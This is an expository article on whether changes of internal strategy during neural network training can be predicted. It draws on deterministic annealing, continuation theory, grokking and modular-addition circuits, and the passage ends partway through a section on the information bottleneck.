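# Can we predict when neural network training settles on one of several internal strategies? Annealing and continuation theory

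## What does it mean for training to commit to a strategy?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function performs a task well. Most tasks have more than one solution. A network trained on sums can memorize the answers or compute them, and both methods give the same output on the training data. Each distinct internal way of solving the training task is a *strategy*. *Commitment* is the point in a training run after which small changes, such as a different order of the training examples, no longer affect which strategy the network ends up with.

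Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, explain why such points matter in practice. If a capability can appear after only a little more training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Researchers who want to predict the change can draw on two older bodies of theory. Deterministic annealing lowers a temperature step by step and computes where one solution to an optimisation problem splits into several. Continuation theory follows a solution as an easy problem gradually turns into a hard one, and locates where the solution's path forks.

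### The loss landscape

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. If the loss is a height and the weights are a position, training is a walk over a landscape with thousands or billions of horizontal directions. *Gradient descent* computes the slope at the current position, takes a small step downhill and repeats. Each step usually uses a small random batch of the data, so the computed slope is only an estimate and the path jitters, which is called *gradient noise*.

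At a *minimum*, the slope is zero and no small step leads down. At a *saddle*, the slope is also zero, but some directions lead up and others lead down, as on a mountain pass. The *basin* of a minimum is the set of starting positions from which noiseless descent ends there. Telling a minimum from a saddle requires the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. None is negative at a minimum, and at least one usually is at a saddle. When an eigenvalue falls to zero, the loss becomes flat in that direction, and a further change may let the network move away along it.

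Gradient descent is slow near saddles because the slope there is small. Barez and colleagues describe how simple networks can move from near one saddle to near the next, with long plateaus in the loss separated by rapid drops, and learn a more complex solution at each drop. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that training has finished.

### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

A landscape in one variable, with height x⁴/4 − rx²/2, shows how solutions can change as r slowly increases. While r is negative, there is one valley, at x = 0, with curvature −r at the bottom. The bottom flattens as r approaches zero. Once r is positive, x = 0 is a hilltop, and two new valleys lie at +√r and −√r.

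Here r is the *control parameter*, a quantity that moves the available solutions as it slowly changes, and r = 0 is a *bifurcation*, a value at which solutions appear, vanish, merge or exchange stability. The two families +√r and −√r are *branches*. The position x is the *order parameter*. It is zero before the split and non-zero after it, and its sign shows which branch the system took. This is a *continuous transition* because the new solutions grow out of the old one and are very close together at first.

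The function x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx has two equally deep valleys when h = 0, at x = −1 and x = +1. If a ball starts in the left valley and h is raised above zero, the right valley becomes deeper, but the ball stays where it is because a ridge stands between them. The left valley disappears only at h ≈ 0.385, and the ball then drops to x ≈ 1.15. If h is then lowered, the ball stays on the right until h ≈ −0.385. The jump makes this a *discontinuous transition*, and the dependence on the path taken is *hysteresis*. Physicists' usual example of a discontinuous transition is water turning to vapour, which Hong and Hong (2025) mention in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* when they apply this vocabulary to language models.

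The valley floor flattens before the continuous split, and a forecaster could detect this by measuring curvature. In the second landscape, the curvature under the ball is still close to 2 when the other valley becomes the better one. It reaches zero only at the edge, and strong enough noise can push the ball over the ridge before then.

### Several strategies for one task

The standard laboratory task is modular addition, in which a network receives a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives an example with p = 5. In the training data, 1 + 2 gives 3, 1 + 4 gives 0, and 3 + 4 gives 2. A lookup table of these sums has no answer for 2 + 4, while a network that has learned the rule answers 1. Both have zero training loss, so training loss cannot distinguish them.

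Beyond the coarse distinction between memorising and computing, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* for a finer one between two ways of computing. Both first place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The Clock algorithm then adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, just as adding three hours to ten o'clock gives one o'clock. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the attention mechanism (the part of a transformer network that lets one input position draw on others) can do this multiplication. Each candidate answer c receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

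The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network needs an operation that ignores sign, such as absolute value, which ordinary network units compute easily. The score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b sit nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the first factor brings the score close to zero. Networks compensate by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in one Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent; with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

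The extra factor also gives a way to tell the two algorithms apart. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, and it was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock. They then trained many networks with different attention strengths, and the networks changed from Pizzas to Clocks as attention got stronger. The boundary was fairly sharp and shifted with network width. Every run they plotted had reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums. However, the boundary separates finished networks with different designs, so it does not show a single network switching from one algorithm to the other.

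Later work disputes that these are two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as implementations of one template. Each unit's frequency reorders the numbers around the circle, and the unit responds to a group of answers that are close together in that order. Combining a handful of frequencies narrows the groups down to one answer. They compare this to two programmers coding the same search procedure with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each design and re-examined networks that Zhong's group had released. The first layer of the supposed Clock had the same disc of averaged points that defines a Pizza, and they conclude that the original Clock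 does not arise naturally in practice.

The later evidence about the geometry of the first layer is strong, but the outputs of Zhong's two example networks still differ measurably in how they depend on a − b. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how large a difference has to be before it counts as a different algorithm. Networks also differ in smaller ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with different learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, far from the Pizza range, but some spread the computation over more frequencies than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that which frequencies a network uses depends on its random starting weights. Any forecast of a strategy therefore has to state how finely it distinguishes strategies. Memorising and computing are the safest pair to work with, because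 they give different outputs on inputs the network wasn't trained on.

### Grokking and induction heads

*Grokking* is generalisation that arrives abruptly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. Training accuracy reaches its ceiling early, while accuracy on held-out examples stays near chance for a long plateau and then rises sharply. Zhao measures the delay as the time at which held-out accuracy passes a threshold divided by the time at which training accuracy passes it. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues analysed networks that had grokked modular addition and found that the circuit computing the answer grew gradually throughout the plateau. Held-out accuracy jumped when that circuit was complete and the memorising parts were disappearing. In an example from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*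 (2026), held-out accuracy climbed to 90 per cent while the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Nearly all clear cases come from small closed tasks, though, and Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to the training of large language models.

*Induction heads* are the best-known case from language models. An induction head is a unit of the attention mechanism that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token (word piece) and predicts whatever followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022 first based their predictions on how common each word was, then formed induction heads in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier context, while the overall loss showed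 only a small bump. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier.

### Sharp curves and the choice of metric

An abrupt change in a performance curve does not by itself show that the network changed abruptly. The debate over this began with model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that no one can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come from the scoring. On addition problems, Quanta Magazine reports,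 a different measure showed larger models getting steadily more of the digits right. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can make this steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent.

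The same thing can happen within one training run. Zhao points out that the probability of the right answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stays at zero, provided some wrong answer is always more probable.

The objection explains some cases but not others. Barez and colleagues list sharp changes that researchers have observed in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that results across random seeds can be bimodal, meaning that otherwise identical runs fall into two clusters with few in between. One would expect this pattern if each run ended with one of two strategies, and a smoother scoring rule does not obviously explain it. The opposite error is also possible, since an average can hide a real change. Hong and Hong trained a small language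 model on Shakespeare and found an abrupt shift in its word statistics that was not visible in the loss curve.

A *progress measure* helps separate these cases. It is a number, computed from the network's internals, that varies continuously as a particular mechanism forms. For modular addition, it can be the strength of the circle frequencies that the finished network uses. If accuracy jumps while the same mechanism grows only a little stronger, the threshold caused the jump. If the outputs stop depending on one mechanism and start depending on another, as in grokking, the strategy has changed, even if the internals changed gradually. To find which mechanism the outputs depend on, researchers can remove each mechanism at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and measure how much performance drops. However, they usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they know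 what to measure.

### Four different moments

"The moment the network changed strategy" can refer to at least four events, which the continuous split from earlier shows separately. Suppose r rises slowly through zero while small random jolts shake the ball. At r = 0 the old solution loses its stability, but the ball is still near x = 0, so an observer sees no change. Soon afterwards a jolt leaves the ball slightly to the right and the slope carries it further, which selects the right-hand branch. This selection is easy to undo at first. At r = 0.1 a steady leftward push of about 0.012 sends the ball to the other valley, whereas at r = 1 it takes 0.385, about thirty times as much. Commitment is the point between these values of r where the choice becomes hard to reverse, and it depends on how large the disturbances are. The fourth event is the visible change in behaviour, which happens at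 about r = 0.81 if the observer can tell only whether x is beyond 0.9.

In a real network, each event needs its own measurement.

- **Loss of stability** shows in the Hessian, when the lowest eigenvalue at the old solution passes through zero. Training seldom rests exactly at a solution, and because many settings of the weights implement the same function, large networks have flat directions anyway. A small eigenvalue alone is a poor alarm.
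- **Selection** calls for an order parameter and many runs. Its date is the earliest checkpoint at which the order parameter tells the runs apart by the strategy they will end with. For the frequencies in modular addition that date may fall before the first training step, in the random starting weights.
- **Commitment** calls for a forked run. Researchers copy a checkpoint, continue training each copy with different noise, and compare the results. One comparison follows the straight line between the two final sets of weights and checks whether the loss rises along the way. Barez and colleagues note that such a barrier suggests different mechanisms, while its absence does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.
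- **Visible change** needs only a behavioural test on held-out examples, with all the dependence on thresholds that such tests bring.

The order of the four can vary. In a discontinuous transition, noise can carry the network over the ridge while the old solution is still stable, and that solution may lose stability only later or never. Hong and Hong report that Rubin and colleagues model grokking as a transition of this type, with memorising and generalising solutions as two competing minima. A method that detects flattening could miss such a transition even if it works as designed.

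Anyone who claims to have predicted a change of strategy needs to specify which of the four events they predicted, which measurement the warning came from, and the *lead time*, the number of training steps between the warning and the event. Annealing and continuation theory applies most directly to the loss of stability and the branches that follow it. How much we can learn from it about the other three events depends on how closely a training run resembles the slow, controlled change that the theory assumes.

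## How does deterministic annealing predict when one solution splits into several?

Deterministic annealing is a method for avoiding poor solutions, and its theory predicts when a solution becomes unstable. Kenneth Rose developed it in the early 1990s for *clustering*, which divides data points into groups and represents each group by a single point, its *prototype*. The usual procedure assigns every data point to the nearest prototype, moves each prototype to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result depends on where the prototypes start. In *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, Rose (1998) ran this procedure from 25 random starts on data from six groups of unequal size and spread. In 80 per cent of the runs, it stopped at an average squared error of 12.5. The best run reached 6.4,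 while deterministic annealing reached 5.7.

### Soft assignments and free energy

Suppose there are k prototypes, y₁ to yₖ. Deterministic annealing gives each data point x a probability pⱼ of belonging to prototype j, so a point can belong partly to several. Let D be the average squared distance between points and prototypes, weighted by these probabilities. Let H be the average entropy of the assignments, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when every assignment is certain and reaches log k when all prototypes are equally likely. The method minimises the *free energy*

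F = D − TH,

where T is the temperature. A high T favours undecided assignments. At T = 0 only the distances count, and the usual clustering problem returns.

For fixed prototypes, setting the derivative of F with respect to each pⱼ to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

pⱼ = exp(−|x − yⱼ|²/T) / Σᵢ exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/T).

Here β is 2/T, twice the more usual 1/T that Rose uses. A prototype at distance d from a data point has weight exp(−βd²/2). For fixed probabilities, the best position for each prototype is the weighted mean of the data. The algorithm alternates between updating the probabilities and moving the prototypes, neither of which can raise F, until the prototypes stop moving. Then it lowers the control parameter T slightly, which is equivalent to raising β, and continues from where it stopped. It makes no random moves, unlike simulated annealing, which explores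 by accepting some uphill steps.

### The critical temperature

At a very high temperature, every pⱼ is close to 1/k wherever the prototypes are, so they all move to the mean of the data. This *collapsed solution* satisfies both steps of the algorithm at every temperature, because prototypes in the same place get equal probabilities and therefore stay at the mean. Whether it is a minimum depends on the temperature.

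To test this, place the mean of the data at zero and move two prototypes slightly apart, to +εv and −εv, where v is a direction of length one. With the best probabilities inserted, each data point contributes

|x|² + ε² − T log 2 − T log cosh(2ε(v·x)/T)

to the free energy. For small u, log cosh u is about u²/2. Averaging over the data, and writing s for the variance of the data along v, the separation changes the free energy by

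ΔF ≈ ε²(1 − 2s/T) = ε²(1 − βs).

The term ε² is the cost of moving the prototypes off the mean. The other term is the gain from assigning points more to the nearer prototype, and it grows with the spread of the data. The cost is greater as long as T > 2s. As T falls, this condition fails first in the direction in which the data vary most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of the data's *covariance matrix*, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ. The collapsed solution therefore loses its stability at

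T = 2λₘₐₓ, or β = 1/λₘₐₓ.

The calculation used only one kind of disturbance, but the full Hessian gives the same threshold. In *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026) list its eigenvalues for n data points. Moving all prototypes together has curvature 2n/k at every temperature. Separating them along a principal axis with variance λ has curvature (2n/k)(1 − βλ), which reaches zero at β = 1/λ. Bayati, Salapaka and Talebi (2026) prove in *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* that the threshold is the same for any number of prototypes greater than one. We can therefore compute the temperature and direction of the first split from the covariance before running the algorithm.

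### Two points and two prototypes

The smallest example has data points at +1 and −1 and prototypes at +m and −m. The variance is 1, so the split should come at β = 1. The point at +1 belongs to the prototype at +m with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2βm)), and the point at −1 belongs to it with the remaining probability. The weighted mean of the two points gives the prototype's next position, and at equilibrium this must equal its present one:

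m = tanh(βm).

The curve tanh(βm) has slope β at m = 0. When β is at most 1, the curve meets the line m only at zero. When β is above 1, it also meets the line at two opposite values of m. This makes m an order parameter, a quantity that is zero before the split and nonzero after it. The positive value is about 0.17 at β = 1.01, 0.66 at β = 1.2, and 0.96 at β = 2. At β = 1.2 the prototypes are well apart, but the assignments are still far from settled, because each data point belongs to the farther prototype with probability 0.17.

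For small m, the free energy is a constant plus m²(1 − β) + β³m⁴/6. Apart from scale, this is the one-variable landscape of the previous section with β − 1 in place of r. The split is continuous, and m grows from zero roughly as √(3(β − 1)) once β exceeds 1.

The split is not guaranteed to be continuous. Rose's derivation stops at second derivatives, and he describes the result as a necessary condition for a split. If there are three or more prototypes and the data are lopsided about the mean along the split direction, the expansion of F also contains a cubic term. Separated prototypes can then have a lower free energy while the collapsed solution is still a local minimum, which makes the transition discontinuous. Felix Arredondo and colleagues prove that the collapsed solution is the only minimum when the temperature 1/β exceeds the squared diameter of the data, which is much higher than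 the critical temperature. Between these two temperatures, the formula guarantees that the collapsed solution is stable against small disturbances, but not that it has the lowest free energy.

### Later splits

After the first split, the same test applies to each cluster, using the covariance of the data weighted by their probability of belonging to that cluster. The cluster splits when T falls to twice the largest eigenvalue of this covariance. For example, four points on a line at −6, −4, 4 and 6 have a variance of 26, so the first split comes at T = 52. Each resulting pair has a variance of about 1, so both pairs split near T = 2. The two temperatures are far apart because the distance between the pairs is much larger than the distance within each pair.

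These later thresholds are harder to predict because the assignment probabilities, and therefore the covariances, depend on the temperature. In his thesis *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* (1991), Rose computed the first critical value exactly and the later ones approximately. One approximation, in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020), is to group the data by their current cluster and take the largest eigenvalue in each group. An exact calculation needs the solution at each temperature, which can be found by solving again at every step or by following the branch with a differential equation, as continuation theory does.

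Algorithms can also detect a split without calculating covariance. *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (Mavridis and Baras, 2022) keeps two copies of every prototype and pushes them slightly apart at each temperature. Above the critical temperature the copies merge again, and below it they separate. The paper also extends the formula from squared distance to a wider family of distance measures, for which the critical temperature is the cluster's largest variance multiplied by a curvature that depends on the measure.

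Some splits don't correspond to real groups. In one of Rose's examples, the data came from six round groups of equal spread, and the number of clusters rose from two to six, one at a time, as the temperature fell. When the temperature reached the value set by the spread of a single group, the six clusters broke up, and a little later there were 19. A round group has no longest axis, so it has no preferred direction of splitting. The 2020 paper likewise shows prototypes separating inside a true cluster because of chance irregularities in its points.

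### Which prototype goes to which side

The formula gives the critical temperature and the axis of the split, but not which prototype moves in which direction along it. In the two-point example, m = +0.66 and m = −0.66 are equally good solutions at β = 1.2, and the sign of the initial disturbance, not the data, determines which one results.

In clustering this matters little, since swapping two prototypes leaves the groups unchanged. With more than two prototypes, the disturbance can have a lasting effect, because four coincident prototypes may separate into two and two or into three and one. Each prototype carries the same weight in the assignment formula, so three in one place attract more of the data than one elsewhere. Rose fixes this by giving each cluster an adjustable weight, which at the optimum equals its share of the data, so that the number of prototypes in each place has no effect.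 Felix Arredondo and colleagues tested annealing on sixteen datasets and found that it removed the dependence on the starting positions in all but one.

This reassurance does not apply to strategies that differ in substance. Relabelling cannot turn a network that memorises sums into one that computes them. If a training run split into those two branches, we could know the time and axis of the split without knowing which strategy the network would adopt.

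### Critical slowing down

The two-point example also shows why there may be warning signs before a solution splits. For small m, tanh(βm) is about βm, so each iteration multiplies a small disturbance by β. Below the threshold, the disturbance shrinks, but more slowly as β approaches 1. Halving it takes about 7 iterations at β = 0.9, 69 at β = 0.99 and 693 at β = 0.999. This slower recovery from small disturbances as a solution nears instability is called *critical slowing down*.

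At exactly β = 1, only the cubic part of tanh shrinks the disturbance, so m takes about 450 iterations to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Growth is also slow just above the threshold. At β = 1.01, a small disturbance takes about 70 iterations to double, so the prototypes can seem to stay together long after the collapsed solution has become unstable.

With general data, each iteration multiplies a separation along an axis with variance λ by βλ. This multiplier is one minus the Hessian eigenvalue, up to the factor 2n/k, so an observer can estimate the curvature by disturbing the solution and timing its recovery. For example, multipliers of 0.8 at β = 0.8 and 0.9 at β = 0.9 suggest a threshold at β = 1, where the multiplier would reach 1. This forecast doesn't require knowing the covariance, but the disturbance must be along the axis with the largest variance, because separations along other axes recover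 faster.

Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for data compression in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*. A rate-distortion problem is to find the fewest bits per item that keep the average error below a limit. Rose had shown that annealing amounts to solving this problem, with the temperature setting the balance between bits and error. In the version that Agmon and colleagues analyse, the prototypes' positions are fixed and the solution specifies how often to use each one. As β rises, prototypes that had zero probability come into use, and a transition occurs each time one does.

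The standard algorithm for such problems, named after Arimoto and Blahut, alternates two steps much like Rose's. Near a solution that uses all the prototypes, the number of iterations it takes is proportional to 1/(−log(1 − λ₀)), where λ₀ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the solution responds to small changes. As β falls back towards a transition, λ₀ goes to zero and the number of iterations grows without limit. In an example with four data points in a plane, the algorithm slowed down about tenfold at each of three transitions. It also slowed down on the other side of the first transition, for reasons described in the paper as not fully understood.

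Their proof assumes that the solution changes continuously with β, so it does not cover discontinuous transitions. They also leave open whether stochastic gradient descent, the noisy method that trains most networks, slows down in the same way. Because the Hessian becomes singular at the critical points, they expect any gradient method to be susceptible to the slowdown if its path has a component along the flat direction. Even a confirmed slowdown would not clearly indicate a transition, because large networks have flat directions anyway.

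### The information bottleneck

Clustering has no labels to predict. The *information bottleneck* brings the theory closer to ordinary training by adding them. It looks for a representation Z of the input X that keeps little information about X but as much as possible about the label Y, by minimising

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z),

where I, the *mutual information*, is the amount that one variable reveals about another. The control parameter β now sets the value of prediction relative to compression. When β is small, the best representation ignores the input altogether, which is the counterpart of all prototypes sitting at the mean.

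Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, applied the second-derivative test to this trivial representation. Suppose that Z begins to depend slightly on some function h of the input. The change lowers the objective if

β > Var(h) / Var(E[h | Y]).

The numerator is the total variance of h, and the denominator is the variance of its class averages. The ratio is 1 when h is constant within each class but differs between classes, and it is large when the classes overlap. The function with the smallest ratio sets the threshold and gives the direction of the split, as the axis of greatest variance does in clustering. This smallest ratio equals 1/ρ², where ρ is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y.

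If two classes are equally common and 20 per cent of their labels are wrong, ρ is 0.6 and the threshold is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Wu and colleagues trained networks on nearly this problem, using the handwritten digits 0 and 1 from the MNIST dataset with 20 per cent label noise. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rose sharply. Limited network size may be one reason the observed threshold is higher than the ideal one, because a network that cannot fully separate the classes behaves as if the labels were noisier. Networks with 128 hidden units per layer started to learn at higher β than networks with 512.

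The agreement was much closer on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, again with 20 per cent label noise. Wu and colleagues predicted a threshold of 1.0483, and the lowest β at which a network beat chance was 1.048. To make the prediction, they first had to train an ordinary classifier on the data to estimate the label probabilities. The tests also started at a high β and lowered it, so they located the point where a network loses what it has learned. Learning starts at the same point as β rises only if there is no hysteresis. Wu and colleagues' theory allows for a difference, because a better solution can exist at a β below 1/ρ², while the trivial one is still stable.

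Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended the test to later transitions. For any representation, they compute a number G, the value of β above which that representation is no longer stable. A transition occurs where the best representation at β has G equal to β. Their algorithm finds the best representation at some β, computes its G, moves β to that value and repeats until G equals β. This lets it skip long ranges of β that contain no transitions. At each transition, the representation gains a new component of correlation between inputs and labels, so they conjecture that a task with c classes has at most c − 1 transitions.

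They tested the method on three problems.

| Task | Predicted transitions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with three inputs and three classes | Two, at β = 2.066 and 5.623 | Both matched. One input separated from the other two at the first, and those two separated at the second |
| Four MNIST digits with noisy labels | Three | The first two matched the points where networks began to learn the digits 3 and 0. Networks learned the digit 1 earlier than predicted |
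| CIFAR10 with 20 per cent label noise | Nine, including 1.21 and 1.61 | The start of learning and many early transitions matched. The method seemed to miss some later ones |

On MNIST the networks learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1 as β increased, from least to most label noise, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR10 the method predicted no transition between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, and the measured information rose smoothly there. Some predicted CIFAR10 transitions have no obvious counterpart in the curves. Wu and Fischer suggest that the misses arise because networks minimise an approximation to the information bottleneck. Because of these misses, and because Wu and Fischer identified the observed CIFAR10 transitions by eye, the evidence is stronger for the start of learning than for later transitions.

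In all the network experiments, β varied between runs. The CIFAR10 curves come from 251 separate networks, each trained to completion at one fixed β. A correct prediction therefore gives the β at which a finished network will have learned a class, but not the training step at which a single run will learn it.

### Known data, slow cooling and equilibrium

The clustering formula assumes that the data's covariance is known and fixed. Bayati and colleagues calculated how much the data must move to cause a split at a fixed temperature. If a stable cluster has largest variance λ, the smallest sufficient shift has a root-mean-square size of √(T/2) − √λ. With λ = 1 and T = 2.42, a root-mean-square shift of 0.1 is enough, so a small change in the data can cause a split, just as a fall in temperature can. Inside a network, each layer receives its input from layers that are still learning, so a threshold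 can move during training.

The theory also assumes that the system reaches equilibrium at each temperature before the temperature changes. If the two-point example instead starts at β = 0.9 with m = 0.001, and β rises by 0.001 after every iteration, the disturbance shrinks until β = 1 and then has to grow back. As a result, m reaches 0.1 only at about β = 1.14, where its equilibrium value is 0.58. Stability still ends at β = 1, as predicted, but the split becomes visible later.

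Raising β ten times more slowly brings the visible split forward only to about β = 1.11, because the disturbance also has ten times as long to decay before the threshold. Adding a fresh disturbance at each temperature and then running enough iterations to settle, as in the method of Mavridis and Baras, removes most of the delay. Because the critical temperatures can be computed, Rose recommends cooling quickly between them and carefully near them. Ordinary training doesn't pause near a threshold, and its disturbances come from gradient noise, whose size and direction aren't chosen to trigger a split.

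## How does continuation theory follow a solution and find its branch points?

Deterministic annealing finds the solution at each new temperature by starting from the previous one and iterating until the solution stops changing. Continuation theory also calculates how fast the solution moves as the control parameter changes, and uses that rate to predict the next solution before computing it. The theory applies to any smooth system of equations with a parameter. Engineers use it, for example, to find the load at which a plate buckles.

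### The path equation

Continuation theory studies equations of the form F(x, λ) = 0, where x is a list of n unknowns, F is a list of n functions and λ is the control parameter. For a neural network, x would be the weights and F the gradient of the loss, which is zero at every minimum and saddle. F_x is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to x, and F_λ is the list of derivatives of F with respect to λ. When F is the gradient of a loss, F_x is the Hessian.

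Suppose that x₀ solves the equations at λ₀ and that F_x is invertible there. By the *implicit function theorem*, each nearby λ then has exactly one solution near x₀, and this solution changes smoothly with λ. Because F stays at zero along the path, its total derivative F_x dx/dλ + F_λ is also zero. This gives the *path equation*

F_x dx/dλ = −F_λ.

In the example with two data points and two prototypes, F is m − tanh(βm). At β = 1.2 the solution is m = 0.659, and the path equation gives dm/dβ = 1.16. Following that slope to β = 1.25 gives m = 0.717, where the true value is 0.710. One step of Newton's method, which solves a linear approximation of the equations around the current guess, reduces the error to less than 0.0001.

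Continuation programs alternate a *predictor* step along the path with *corrector* steps back to it. Following the path in small steps takes more computation, but after a large step the corrector may fail to converge or may land on a different branch (Kumar, Pichi and Rozza, 2026, *Bifurcation curve detection with deflation for multiparametric PDEs*). If it lands on a different branch, the computed solution changes abruptly even though the old branch continues.

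### Going round a fold

The path equation breaks down where F_x has no inverse, as happens in the tilted landscape x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx from the first section. The landscape's slope is F = x³ − x − h, so the path equation is (3x² − 1) dx/dh = 1. In the left valley, the solution moves at a rate of 0.5 when h = 0, and the rate grows without limit as h approaches 0.385, where the valley disappears.

At that point the curve of solutions turns back towards smaller h. It runs along the top of the ridge until h = −0.385, where it turns again and follows the right valley. Each turning point is called a *fold*. Near a fold, a given value of h has either two solutions or none, so h can't be used to measure progress along the curve.

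*Pseudo-arclength continuation* solves this by treating λ as one more unknown and measuring progress by the distance s along the curve. With dots for derivatives with respect to s, the direction of the curve satisfies F_x ẋ + F_λ λ̇ = 0 and |ẋ|² + λ̇² = 1. The program moves a distance Δs in this direction and then solves F = 0 together with

ẋ₀·(x − x₀) + λ̇₀(λ − λ₀) = Δs.

The extra equation keeps the corrected point on a plane perpendicular to the step. At the fold in the example, F_x is 0, F_h is −1, and the curve points in the x direction. The matrix for the combined equations has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its determinant is 1, so Newton's method still works.

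A ball in this landscape would fall into the other valley at the fold. The program instead follows the ridge, so it finds the ridge's height and how large a disturbance would push the ball over before the fold. The curvature at the bottom of the valley doesn't provide this information for discontinuous transitions.

### Detecting and classifying branch points

Along a smooth path, new solutions can meet the one being followed only where F_x is singular, meaning it has a zero eigenvalue. A program can track the eigenvalues or, with less computation, check the sign of the determinant of F_x, which changes when one eigenvalue crosses zero. Farrell, Beentjes and Birkisson (2016), in *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams*, point out that the sign does not change when two eigenvalues cross together. A round cluster in the plane can produce such a double crossing.

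At a singular point where F_x has one zero eigenvalue, let v be the eigenvector for that eigenvalue. When F is a gradient, the type of singular point depends on whether changing λ pushes the solution along v and on how F varies along v.

| Type | Simplest equation | Solutions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, or saddle-node | x² − λ = 0 | None for λ < 0; one stable and one unstable for λ > 0 | v·F_λ is not zero |
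| Transcritical | x² − λx = 0 | x = 0 and x = λ cross and exchange stability | v·F_λ is zero, and F has a quadratic term along v |
| Pitchfork | x³ − λx = 0 | x = 0 loses stability, and two new branches ±√λ appear | v·F_λ is zero, and the lowest term along v is cubic |

Symmetry, such as that between two interchangeable prototypes, usually removes the quadratic term. In clustering, lopsided data can add a cubic term to the free energy. This becomes a quadratic term in the slope and makes the split transcritical. A pitchfork can also produce a jump if its cubic term has the opposite sign. The side branches then exist before the split and are unstable, so the system has no nearby branch to move to when x = 0 loses stability. Predicting whether the change will be gradual or a jump therefore requires classifying the branch point as well as finding the zero eigenvalue.

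To switch branches at a pitchfork, the program takes a short step from the branch point along +v or −v and corrects the result. Trying both signs finds both new branches. As with Rose's critical temperature, the calculation doesn't show which branch a real system will follow.

### What a small asymmetry does

A small imperfection usually destroys a pitchfork bifurcation. Suppose the symmetric landscape of the first section is tilted slightly, so that the equation is x³ − rx − h = 0 with h = 0.01. As r rises, the single valley shifts smoothly to the right and becomes the right-hand branch. Its curvature falls to about 0.11 near r = −0.055 and then rises again without reaching zero. The left-hand valley appears at a fold near r = 0.088 and never joins the other branch.

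A program that follows the right-hand branch meets no singular point, so it detects no split. However, the outcome is easier to predict than before, because a slow increase in r without noise always ends on the right-hand branch. No symmetry relates memorising to computing, so an exact pitchfork between them would be a coincidence, and a preferred branch with a separate, detached one is more likely.

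Farrell and colleagues developed *deflated continuation* to find detached branches. After finding a solution x*, the program multiplies F by (1/|x − x*|² + 1). This factor grows so fast near x* that the product no longer approaches zero there, while all other solutions remain. Newton's method, restarted from the same guess, then either finds a different solution or fails. The program repeats this at each value of λ, without computing eigenvalues. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no more solutions.

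### The information bottleneck as a continuation problem

*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) combines annealing and continuation. It writes BA_β for one round of the information bottleneck version of the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm, and defines F as the difference between a representation and its update under BA_β. The solutions of F = 0 include the optimal representations, and the path equation describes how they move as β changes.

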